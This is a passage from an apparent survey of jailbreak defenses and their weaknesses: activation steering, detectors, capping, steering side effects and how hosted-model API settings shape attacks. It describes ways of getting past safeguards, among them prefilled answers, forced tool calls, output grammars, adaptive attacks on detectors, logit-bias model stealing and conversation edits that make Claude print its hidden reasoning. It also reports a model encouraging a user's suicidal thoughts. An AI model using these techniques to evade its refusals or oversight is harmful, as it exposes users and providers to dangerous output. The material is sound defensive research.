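A conditional defense tries to avoid over-refusal by steering only when a detector finds signs of harm. Let m be the share of attacks that the detector misses, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Let A₀ and A₁ be the attack success rates without and with steering, and R₀ and R₁ the corresponding rates of over-refusal. If the requests that the detector gets wrong are otherwise typical, then

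attack success = m·A₀ + (1 − m)·A₁

over-refusal = f·R₁ + (1 − f)·R₀

Steering only the requests that a detector flags makes strong steering practical, but the defense is then only as reliable as the detector. Suppose steering cuts attack success from 80% to 5% but raises over-refusal from 2% to 95%, which makes it unusable on every request. With a detector that misses 5% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, attack success is about 9% and over-refusal about 3%. If attackers learn to evade the detector half the time, attack success rises to about 43%, even though the steering itself works as well as before.

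A detector need not give a yes-or-no answer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to give every token a value g between 0 and 1. The new activation is

(1 − g) · original activation + g · steered activation

If full steering would add 4 along some direction, a g of 0.1 adds 0.4 and a g of 0.9 adds 3.6. This takes very little computation compared with the rest of the layer. One weakness is that the classifier has to score single tokens after learning from averages over whole texts. It learns from averages because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic.

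Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the method on toxic language, not jailbreaks. It reduced toxicity with less damage to the model's general abilities than steering every token. It also outperformed three other conditional methods, including CAST, which decides whether to steer by comparing activations with a stored direction.

Projection-aware steering needs no separate detector, because the projection onto the steering direction plays that role. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, find the boundary that best separates, say, honest from dishonest answers, and change only the tokens on the wrong side. One version moves those tokens to a fixed target on the right side. The other reflects them across the boundary, so a token that is further off gets a larger correction. With a boundary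 of 4 and a target of 6, the two versions compare with capping as follows:

| Original projection | Moved to target | Reflected | Capped with a floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The team used system prompts that told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo the effect by steering. Uniform steering restored honesty and compassion about as well as the selective versions, but it did the most damage to general abilities and made long conversations repetitive. The main benefit of the selective versions was therefore that they left unchanged the tokens that needed no correction. These tests did not measure refusals of dangerous requests, but the same honesty direction also worked in quite different settings, including a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

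Capping is selective in the same way, and its inventors did test it on jailbreaks. *The Assistant Axis* used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without a defense, 65% to 89% of the responses were harmful, depending on the model. Capping reduced the number of harmful responses by nearly 60% on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering their scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. More than a quarter of the responses were therefore still harmful. The result may be somewhat optimistic, since the team chose the layers and the floor using the same kinds of prompts and tests.

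Capping cannot catch every harmful answer because its direction measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, which is only a rough guide to harm. An angel character and a demon character are about equally far from the usual one, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Capping can help even without an attacker, because models also drifted from their usual character in long conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation, Llama without capping ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping prevented this.

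### How the defenses compare

The studies used different models, attacks and judges, so readers cannot use the table to rank the defenses. Every defense in the table requires control over how the model generates text, so the access column lists only what each one needs beyond that.

| Defense | Access needed | Attack success | Over-refusal | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Token probabilities, fine-tuned copy | 83% to 4% (Vicuna); 69% to 67% in a retest (Qwen 2.5) | XSTest: 20.0% to 28.4% (Llama 2 7B) | 3% to 7% more time |
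| SSD | Token probabilities, small model with the same vocabulary | Prefills: 33–35% to 4–10% (Llama 2 7B) | XSTest: 20.0% to 20.8% (Llama 2 7B) | 8% to 29% less time |
| SafeProbing | Token probabilities, fine-tuned copy | 69% to 5% (Qwen 2.5) | Blocked 7% of XSTest (Qwen 2.5) | 12% to 48% more time |
| TrajGuard | Activations | 75% to 5% (Vicuna) | XSTest: up 1.5 points (Vicuna) | 5.2 ms per token |
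| Jailbreak Antidote | Activations | 39% to 0% (Llama 3 70B); 37% to 22% (Llama 3.1 8B) | Little change on ordinary requests | Negligible |
| Capping | Activations | Harmful responses down nearly 60% | No loss on four ability tests | A small calculation per capped layer |
| Scaled conditional steering | Activations | Tested on toxicity instead | Less damage to abilities than uniform steering | A small calculation per layer |
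| Projection-aware steering | Activations | Tested on dishonesty and dismissiveness instead | Less damage to abilities than uniform steering | A small calculation per steered layer |

SSD, SafeProbing and TrajGuard have the best combination of low attack success and little over-refusal. All three respond to the answer as it develops, when a disguised request is easier to recognize. SafeProbing and TrajGuard stop the answer, as output classifiers do, rather than steer it.

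### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

An average over several attacks understates the risk from someone who can try them all. On Vicuna protected by TrajGuard, the average success rate was 5%, but the most successful of the 12 attacks worked on 16% of requests. If the attacks succeeded independently, at least one would work on about 47% of requests. The true figure is probably lower, because the same requests tend to succeed under different attacks, but it cannot be below 16%.

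That calculation still assumes *static* attacks, which do not take the defense into account. An *adaptive* attacker knows or guesses how the defense works and changes the attack until it succeeds. Static tests are useful for comparing defenses and finding obvious failures, but an attack success rate of zero only means that those particular attacks stopped working. SafeDecoding lost most of its benefit against a different set of existing attacks, even without an adaptive attacker.

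In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to each of 12 published defenses defeated most of them, including many whose original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. None of the defenses in the table was among the 12, and none of the results above comes from an attack designed to defeat the defense being tested. For example, SSD's developers used only publicly available jailbreak prompts, and SafeProbing's developers used some prompts written to defeat a different model.

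We therefore don't know how well any of these defenses would hold up. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with full access to the model and TrajGuard could in theory keep the activations out of the harmful region, and they call this an open challenge for all defenses of this kind. Such an attack may be hard in practice, because the answer would also have to stay useful and pass the model's own check.

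Xu and colleagues suggest making SafeDecoding less predictable by randomizing the steering strength and the number of steered tokens. This would stop attacks that depend on exact settings. It would not help against an attack that also works on the expert, because the expert's predictions would then differ little from the original model's, leaving little to amplify at any setting.

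## Does steering for harmless purposes weaken a model's safeguards?

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as getting shorter answers or output in a fixed format. This often makes a model easier to jailbreak, even if attackers have no control over the steering. The effect varies widely, and some steering vectors make a model safer. Researchers disagree about the cause, but two of them found a fix that removed most of the damage in their tests.

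### Random vectors and harmless features

Even a random vector can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random vectors to the activations of several open models while the models answered JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. Without steering, none of the models gave a harmful answer. Random vectors raised the rate of harmful answers to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 vectors and all 100 requests, the rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's rate varied widely by topic, from 0.1% for economic harm to 13% for fraud and deception.

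The judge, a language model, counted incoherent answers as safe, and a human check confirmed 94 of 100 of its "harmful" labels. Llama's score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only ordinary performance would have missed the problem. However, the vectors' length was a large fraction of a typical activation's length.

The team also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into interpretable parts. With 817 of them, Llama complied with at least one request it would otherwise have refused. That count overstates the danger because each feature was tried on 100 requests. A feature with only a 1.7% chance of unlocking each request would unlock at least one about 82% of the time. The average rate was again 4.6%, so interpretable features did about as much damage as random vectors.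 The worst feature, which represented a point of grammar, unlocked 35 of the 100 requests.

It was hard to predict which harmful requests a feature would make the model answer. Success in one category of harm poorly predicted success in another, so a developer could not identify dangerous features by testing each one on a few requests. On a public interface for steering Llama, a feature with a harmless label led the model to answer several harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues also showed that someone who can only steer a model and read its answers can find vectors that make it answer many different harmful requests. On average, these vectors produced about four times as many harmful answers as random ones.

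Vectors derived from harmful training can do broader damage. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived a vector from a copy of Qwen 3.5 27B fine-tuned to write insecure code. Adding this vector to the original model produced harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, most of them unrelated to code.

### Vectors that developers would want to use

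Random vectors have no practical use, so in *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two useful vectors derived from harmless examples. One made models more willing to answer, and the other made them write in JSON, a format that software can read easily. In the tests, attackers could send prompts and read answers but could not see or change the steering.

Both vectors worked as intended, but they also made the models less safe. The compliance vector cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, but the model also answered 38.5% of harmful requests, up from 2%. That increase is not very surprising, because the team made the vector by reversing a direction that separates refusals from compliance. The JSON vector had no such connection to refusal, yet it raised the share of harmful requests answered by Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%, while raising the share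 of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded on 77% of 400 requests against the unsteered Llama 2, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but Xiong and colleagues ran them on only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's gains of 4 and 6 percentage points represent two and three requests.

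A developer might hope to avoid this by specifying what the method should preserve. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé used five methods to reduce over-refusal in four open models. For four of the methods, they added examples of correct refusals to the data used to compute the vector. The fifth, *partial orthogonalization*, removes from the over-refusal vector whatever it shares with the direction for correct refusals.

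The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a safe answer, before and after steering. The jailbreak results come from 25 jailbreak prompts applied to 100 requests.

| Model | Direct requests, difference of means | Jailbreaks, difference of means | Jailbreaks, partial orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% to 93% | 55% to 27% | 55% to 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% to 86% | 60% to 44% | 60% to 48% |
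| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% to 87% | 92% to 77% | 92% to 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% to 96% | 60% to 44% | 60% to 50% |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, while safety on direct requests usually changed little. A developer who tested only direct requests would have approved most of these steering vectors.

Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request toward those of harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests that sound alarming therefore also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. Conversely, steering every request toward refusal makes the model more likely to refuse harmless ones.

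*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest range of effects, from an audit of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, computing each one by contrasting a model's activations on opposite answers to the same questions. Steering Qwen 2.5 14B toward self-awareness raised attack success from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak.

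That result was unusual, since steering without a jailbreak typically changed attack success by less than 15 points. When two members of the team later steered the same model toward the same trait, using a different judge, attack success on direct requests rose by at most 8 points. The 42% figure may therefore depend heavily on the judge or other details of the test.

When the vectors were combined with simple jailbreaks, the change in attack success ranged from a 57-point increase to a 50-point decrease. A vector's purpose did not reliably predict its effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the models harder to jailbreak.

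Steering can also have side effects on behavior other than refusals. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured how steering for one purpose affects nine aspects of safety in three models. Vectors meant to reduce false statements also changed how often the models agreed with left-leaning opinions. The largest shifts were 25% to the right and 28% to the left.

### Does the damage come from overlap with refusal?

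Li and colleagues examined whether the refusal direction could explain these changes in attack success. They compared each trait vector's cosine similarity to that direction with how fast attack success rose or fell as they increased the steering strength. In five of the six models, similarity accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in that rate between vectors. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed away from refusal and less often with vectors that pointed toward it. In the two vectors they checked for over-refusal, it changed in the opposite direction from attack success.

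Overlap mattered more in larger models. On Qwen 2.5 32B, a similarity of −0.1 went with a rise of about 19 points per unit of steering strength, compared with about 4 on Llama 2 7B. On the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, similarity explained almost none of the variation. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from the jailbreak with the clearest effect, and the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

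Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the 30 most damaging features and the refusal direction. Their average similarity was 0.027, which is not far from chance. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity about 1/√4096, or 0.016, above or below zero. Of the seven worst features, four leaned slightly toward one end of the refusal direction and three toward the other. If they all worked by pushing the model away from refusal, they should lean the same way.

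| | Korznikov and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors checked for overlap | The 30 most damaging features | All trait vectors, harmful and protective |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2, Gemma and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 |
| Measure of damage | Number of direct harmful requests unlocked | Change in attack success with steering strength, under a jailbreak |
| Overlap with refusal | Close to chance | Strongly related to damage in five of six models |

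Both results can be right because they involve different kinds of vectors. The trait vectors vary widely in how far they point toward or away from refusal, so overlap can explain why some do more damage than others. The features hardly overlap with refusal, so they must cause damage in some other way. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the features interfere with the calculations that lead to a refusal. As evidence, they note that random vectors did much less damage in late layers, after most of those calculations have taken place.

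But a vector that overlaps little with the refusal direction at the layer where it is added could still weaken that direction in later layers. A feature could also overlap with one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. It would help to measure the strength of the refusal direction in later layers while a feature is active. Measuring the overlap of all 1,000 features would also help, since looking only at the 30 worst cannot establish whether overlap distinguishes damaging features from harmless ones.

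Xiong and colleagues propose a different kind of overlap. A probe can recognize harmful requests by multiplying an activation h by a fixed list of weights w to get a score, w · h. Adding a steering vector v with strength α changes the score by α(w · v). If v points away from harmfulness, every request scores as more harmless on the probe, and the rest of the model may treat it as more harmless too. On the team's two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60% of the steered harmful requests landed on the harmless side, but this is weak evidence because such maps distort distances. Their finding that steering mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer is better supported, and it fits the evidence that safety training also mainly affects those tokens.

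Li and colleagues tested the overlap explanation directly by subtracting the part of each trait vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the vectors' average effect on attack success by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore predicts the damage well but directly causes only a small part of it. Vectors that oppose this direction probably also oppose other parts of the model's refusal mechanism. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction from the model itself usually left most refusals in place.

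### Repairing a vector

If the known refusal direction is the wrong one to remove, a program can search for a better one. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train a direction for each steering vector, remove the vector's component along that direction, and rescale the result to the vector's original length. Training adjusts the direction so that the steered model keeps refusing harmful requests, including jailbroken ones. It also requires that the vector keep nearly all of its intended effect and that refusals of harmless requests not increase.

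The trained direction can differ from the refusal direction, so the repair can do more than cancel the damage. Suppose the first number of a vector measures refusal and the second measures the wanted trait. The vector (−1, 3) promotes the trait but pushes away from refusal. Removing the refusal direction, (1, 0), gives (0, 3), which has no effect on refusal. Removing a trained direction of (−0.8, 0.6) instead gives (1.08, 1.44), or about (1.9, 2.5) after stretching it back to its original length. This repaired vector keeps most of the trait and pushes toward refusal.

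The results fit this picture. The table shows average attack success over three traits, using direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Steering | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On both Qwen models, attacks were less successful with the repaired vectors than with no steering. The repaired vectors' intended effect averaged 88% to 113% of the original, depending on the model. On XSTest, over-refusal was at most 3.2 points higher than without steering. Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separate from the part that produces the intended effect.

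The separation depends on both limits. In a test on Llama, dropping the limit on over-refusal raised false refusals by 13 points. Dropping both limits raised them by 50 points and reversed the intended effect. Removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success a little further on Qwen 7B but eliminated more than half of the intended effect.

Each vector also needs its own repair. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had trained for three traits and removed the average from a vector for sycophancy. Steering with that vector then raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. Removing a direction trained for that vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Training one direction takes about 90 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor for the smaller models, which is practical for a provider with a few fixed vectors but would be much harder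 for a service that lets users combine thousands of features.

Goyal and Daumé warned that tuning a vector on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones. Li and Kasneci's results are encouraging on this point, because the repair also worked against the three jailbreaks, out of six, that were not used in training. But none of the attacks targeted the repair itself. In the worst case, with strong steering on Llama, a repaired vector still raised one jailbreak's success rate by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 for the original vector.

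A developer can also make the model itself less sensitive to steering. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) found that small shifts in activations can bring back harmful answers, and that training a model with such shifts makes its refusals more stable without reducing its general abilities. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) extends the idea to other disturbances, including random changes to the weights and *quantization*, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. This training could protect against many vectors at once, whereas Li and Kasneci's method has to repair each one separately.

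### Is the effect really one-sided?

These studies suggest that disturbing a model at random weakens its refusals more readily than it strengthens them, which would mean that attackers benefit from any careless change to a model. But the tests could hardly have shown the opposite. The models that Korznikov and colleagues steered gave no harmful answers before steering, so steering could not make them look safer. Siu and colleagues did not test steering toward refusal, partly because attacks on their models already succeeded less than 5% of the time and partly because the refusal direction tends to make models refuse everything.

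Even a disturbance that favors neither side appears asymmetric when the starting point is near zero. Suppose the disturbance is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of an answer by 2.

| Answered without disturbance | Log-odds lowered by 2 | Log-odds raised by 2 | Average with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 28% | 14% |
| 50% | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| 95% | 72% | 99% | 86% |

On average, random steering makes a model answer more of the requests it almost always refuses. It should also make the model refuse more of the requests it almost always answers, but Korznikov and colleagues did not measure this over-refusal. If over-refusal does increase, random steering makes the model less reliable in general rather than specifically more compliant.

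Li and Kasneci also steered with each vector reversed, which allows a rough check. Averaging the effects of a vector and its reverse cancels any effect that simply flips sign with the vector, leaving the net effect of disturbing the model. The table gives changes in attack success, averaged over the same traits and attacks as before.

| Model | No steering | Change with the vector | Change with the vector reversed | Average change |
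|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | +10.5 points | −7.6 points | +1.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | +17.8 points | −5.0 points | +6.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | +11.0 points | +3.4 points | +7.2 points |

The net increase in attack success is small for Qwen 7B, where the rate could rise or fall, and largest for Llama, where it could hardly fall. This would be expected if the asymmetry between increases and decreases came mostly from the rates before steering. It does not rule out that Llama's safeguards are fragile, since steering in either direction made attacks on it more successful, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

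Disturbing a model's calculations can also make an attack less effective. Li and Kasneci steered Qwen 7B toward shorter answers, which raised average attack success by 8.0 points. But the same vector lowered the success of one attack by 20.9 points. That attack adds an optimized string of characters after the request. Such strings depend on fine details of the model's calculations, so changing those calculations may stop them from working.

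A fairer test would add random vectors while a model responds to harmful requests that it refuses about half the time, for example under a moderately effective jailbreak. If refusals are especially fragile, the share of harmful answers should rise on average. If it stays near half, the earlier results mostly reflect the models' starting refusal rates. The same test on harmless requests would show whether over-refusal also rises.

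A well-aligned model already refuses nearly all direct harmful requests, so a developer who applies a steering vector chosen without regard to safety can raise the refusal rate only slightly but can lower it a lot.

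## What changes when the provider runs the model?

A provider that hosts a model controls every step of the calculation, so it can add a steering vector to the activations, change the token probabilities, run a classifier on the text or stop an answer halfway. Users can see and change only what the service allows. The two-model attacks on open models, for example, need the probability of every token at every step, which providers do not normally reveal.

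Hosting therefore gives the provider more power to steer the model than an attacker has, but how much more depends on the API. Providers have added settings that let developers read token probabilities, change them or fix part of an answer in advance. Each setting has an ordinary purpose but also gives users a little of the provider's power to steer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew several of these settings from their strongest models. Hardly any service exposes activations, and the harmful answers that Korznikov and colleagues obtained through a public steering interface illustrate the risk of doing so.

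### Reading and changing token probabilities

Some APIs return *log probabilities*, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A token with a probability of 67% has a log probability of about −0.4. Developers use them to judge how sure a model is, for example when it sorts customer messages into categories. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, a developer can request log probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position.

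Guided decoding through an API requires a service that both returns token probabilities and continues from text the caller supplies. When Liu and colleagues detoxified GPT-3 this way, their program read GPT-3's probabilities at each step, combined them with the scores of two small models, chose a token, added it to the text and had GPT-3 continue from there. The method doesn't work if the service returns probabilities but always starts a new answer.

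*Logit bias* lets users change the probabilities. They list tokens, each with a number from −100 to 100, and the service adds these numbers to the logits before it samples. In the weather example, a bias of 1 raises the probability of *purple* from 9% to 21%, and a bias of 5 raises it to 94%. A value near −100 bans a token, and a value near 100 forces it. A developer might use this to restrict a model to "yes" and "no" or to keep a competitor's name out of its answers.

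Like a steering vector at the last layer, logit bias adds the same numbers at every step, whatever the model has written so far.

OpenAI has withdrawn log probabilities from its strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in text before it answers, came out without log probabilities on September 3, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Three smaller models in the family still return them, but only with reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November and do not support them at all, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. The guides give no reason for the change. Neither includes logit bias among the settings that developers must remove, although the reference page warns that support varies by model.

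### Temperature, prefills and forced tool calls

Developers lower the temperature to make answers more repeatable and raise it to make them more varied. Temperature is a crude way to steer a model, since developers cannot use it to favor one topic or opinion over another. But a higher temperature makes the model depart more often from its most likely answer, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal.

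OpenAI has dropped temperature and top-p from its newest models under the same conditions as log probabilities. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from its Python library on August 20, 2026. Its *Claude Platform release notes* describe them as long deprecated.

A prefill gives much more direct control. Developers have used prefills to skip a model's introductory remarks or to start an answer in the right format, for example with an opening bracket for JSON. But a prefill also sets the first few tokens, where safety training has most of its effect, so a harmful prefill can often get past a model's refusals.

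Claude Sonnet 4 still accepted prefills in 2025, when Zhang and colleagues used them to test its refusals. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, rejects them with an error, as does Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead. This often achieves the same result for harmless purposes, but a model can refuse a harmful instruction, whereas it cannot remove prefilled text from the start of its answer.

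A *tool* is a function that the developer's software offers the model, such as a database search. To use it, the model writes a structured call instead of ordinary prose. Developers may want to force a call when the next part of their program expects data and would crash if it received a paragraph of explanation. Forcing a call resembles a prefill because it prevents the model from opening with the sentence that would normally begin a refusal.

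OpenAI's reference page still lists options that require the model to call at least one tool or a particular tool. Anthropic ended both options with Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Developers now name the tool in their instructions and turn on a "strict" setting, which guarantees that any call the model makes has the right structure. The model can still choose not to call a tool, so it can again answer in prose, including with a refusal.

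### How two controls exposed part of a model

Controls that are harmless individually can reveal more in combination than the provider intended. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary API requests to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, the matrix W that turns the final activation into logits.

The attack works because a model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its activations. In the earlier model with two-number activations, the row for *Sorry* is (1, 0) and the row for *Sure* is (0, 1). If we add a third token, *Well*, with the row (1, 1), its logit is always the sum of the other two. The activation (3, 4) gives the logits 3, 4 and 7, and (5, 4) gives 5, 4 and 9. Someone who saw only the logits could therefore discover that they come from two numbers, and how each token's logit depends on them.

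The attack recovers W only up to changes that a matching change in the activations would cancel out. For example, doubling every activation and halving every entry of W would produce the same logits, so nobody can tell from the logits which version the provider uses.

OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not all the logits. But users could apply a logit bias to raise any other token into the top five, and so obtain log probabilities across the whole vocabulary. The team tested the attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

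| Model | Numbers per activation | Cost of finding that number | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were right. The team did not try to recover the full layer of the GPT-3.5 models, and deleted the data it had collected.

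Knowing W does not let anyone steer the model's activations, which exist only on the provider's computers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the calculations before the last layer are not linear. The attack matters more as a warning about API design. Anthropic, which offered no logit bias, was not vulnerable, according to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

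Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies limited requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities. This makes the attack more expensive but not impossible, since the team could also work out the logits from the chosen tokens alone, at roughly ten times the cost. They had considered removing logit bias altogether, but pointed out that researchers used it for controlled generation, as in FUDGE. They also considered adding noise to the logits, which makes the model less useful, and replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would block the attack but also many legitimate uses.

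Zhang, Rando and colleagues show in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that a few log probabilities from one request are enough to determine the numerical format in which a hosted model computes its logits. They found 32-bit numbers in GPT-4 and 16-bit numbers in the newer GPT-4o. They also tested Google's Gemini 2.0, so Google was still returning log probabilities for that model after the 2024 changes.

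### Protecting a model's reasoning

Anthropic has explained the purpose of one newer restriction on the text around a model's reasoning. Its API returns the reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks". The developer's program sends these blocks back with each new message, along with the rest of the conversation, so the model can build on its earlier work.

Until recently, the program could change the earlier conversation without changing the thinking blocks. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a user could edit the conversation so that Claude would decrypt and print its reasoning. Anthropic describes such edits as a common technique for *distillation*, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. It objects that models trained this way can gain dangerous capabilities without Anthropic's safeguards.

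The API now checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before a thinking block are the same as when the model generated the block. If they are not, the API returns an error, or removes the block if the developer has chosen that option. On Fable 5.1 and three other models, the check applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from those accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts.

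OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2, whose main API discards the model's earlier reasoning after certain edits to the conversation. OpenAI does not state a motive, but it warns that this can make answers worse and that the model may use extra tokens repeating its work.

Anthropic says its rule is meant to make distillation harder, which is a different goal from stopping jailbreaks. But the rule also removes one way for users to steer a model, because they can no longer place its genuine reasoning in a conversation that never took place.

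### What developers and researchers lose

Many programs edited earlier messages for good reasons, such as summarizing old parts of a long conversation to save space, inserting reminders or changing the available tools partway through. Anthropic now offers functions for summarizing a conversation and changing tools, but developers have to adapt their software to use them. Developers who instead let the API drop thinking blocks may pay for significantly more output.

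Some of the problems come from how providers make the changes. After OpenAI responded to the model-stealing attack, a developer complained in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* on its forum that a program had suddenly stopped working. The bias still affected which tokens the model chose, but it no longer affected the log probabilities the program read.

Two years later, developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could not tell whether OpenAI had removed log probabilities or the service was broken. One found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a single log probability per position but failed with a general server error when asked for two. Another later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

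When a provider hides logits, researchers lose a way to check what it does. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness as Carlini and colleagues at about the same time, and used it to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo had activations of about 4,096 numbers. They also argued that the leak could be useful, because outsiders can use logits to detect certain kinds of changes to a model or to identify which model wrote an answer. Without this evidence, users have to trust the provider's announcements. For example, the hidden steering that Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 would be hard to prove from text alone.

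Experiments on hosted models also become harder to repeat. Researchers often set the temperature to zero so that others can check their results, but GPT-6.2 does not allow this. OpenAI has deprecated the *seed*, a number that made repeated requests return the same answer as far as possible. Nobody could reproduce the GPT-3 experiment by Liu and colleagues on GPT-6.2, because the experiment needs token probabilities, which GPT-6.2 does not provide.

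Outside researchers who try to extract a model's raw reasoning may lose their access. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, warns that such attempts may violate its usage policy and lead to suspension. Users are supposed to rely on official summaries instead. The structured access that Charnock and colleagues discuss could give approved researchers back some of the tools they lose when the provider runs the model, without opening those tools to everyone.

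### What users can still steer

OpenAI and Anthropic still offer enforced output formats, which many businesses depend on. A developer supplies a *schema*, which lists the fields an answer must contain, or a *grammar*, a set of rules for which sequences of symbols are valid. At each step, the service finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid answer, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities. If a format ruled out *sunny* in the weather example, the probability of *cold* would rise from 24% to 73%, and that of *purple* from 9% to 27%.

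An enforced output grammar also fits the common formula of guided decoding, with a reward of zero for valid tokens and minus infinity for invalid ones. Unlike logit bias, it allows different tokens depending on the text so far. The grammar doesn't check whether an answer is harmful, and a format designed for data may not allow the model to write a refusal. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, June 2026) reports that enforced output grammars can weaken refusals, including those of hosted models.

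OpenAI supports schemas and lets developers write their own grammars for tool calls. Anthropic supports schemas for answers and tool calls, and recommends them instead of forced calls. Removing output formats would hurt ordinary customers far more than removing logit bias did. A provider can more easily keep them and either train the model to behave safely within a format or let it refuse outside the format.

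Users can also generate several answers and choose among them, which requires only the text of the answers. OpenAI's reference page lists a maximum of 128 answers per request, though support for this setting may also vary by model. Users can still generate repeated answers if the provider withdraws controls over single tokens.

### Why a safety test may not hold under other settings

The settings a provider exposes also determine how informative its safety tests are, because a test that samples answers in one way is weak evidence about the answers a user could get by sampling in another. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using a *jailbreak oracle*, which should determine whether a model, given a request and a sampling method, could produce a harmful answer that is not too improbable.

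Any particular long answer is extremely improbable, so the team sets the limit relative to typical answers. By default, a harmful answer counts if its probability is at least one ten-thousandth of the average for answers of the same length. If the average were one in a million, the limit would be one in ten billion.

With ten candidates for each token, there are 10^20 possible 20-token answers, which is too many to check. The team's program, Boa, first samples ten ordinary answers. If none is harmful, it explores less likely continuations, using a language model's ratings to decide which to pursue first, and stops after ten minutes.

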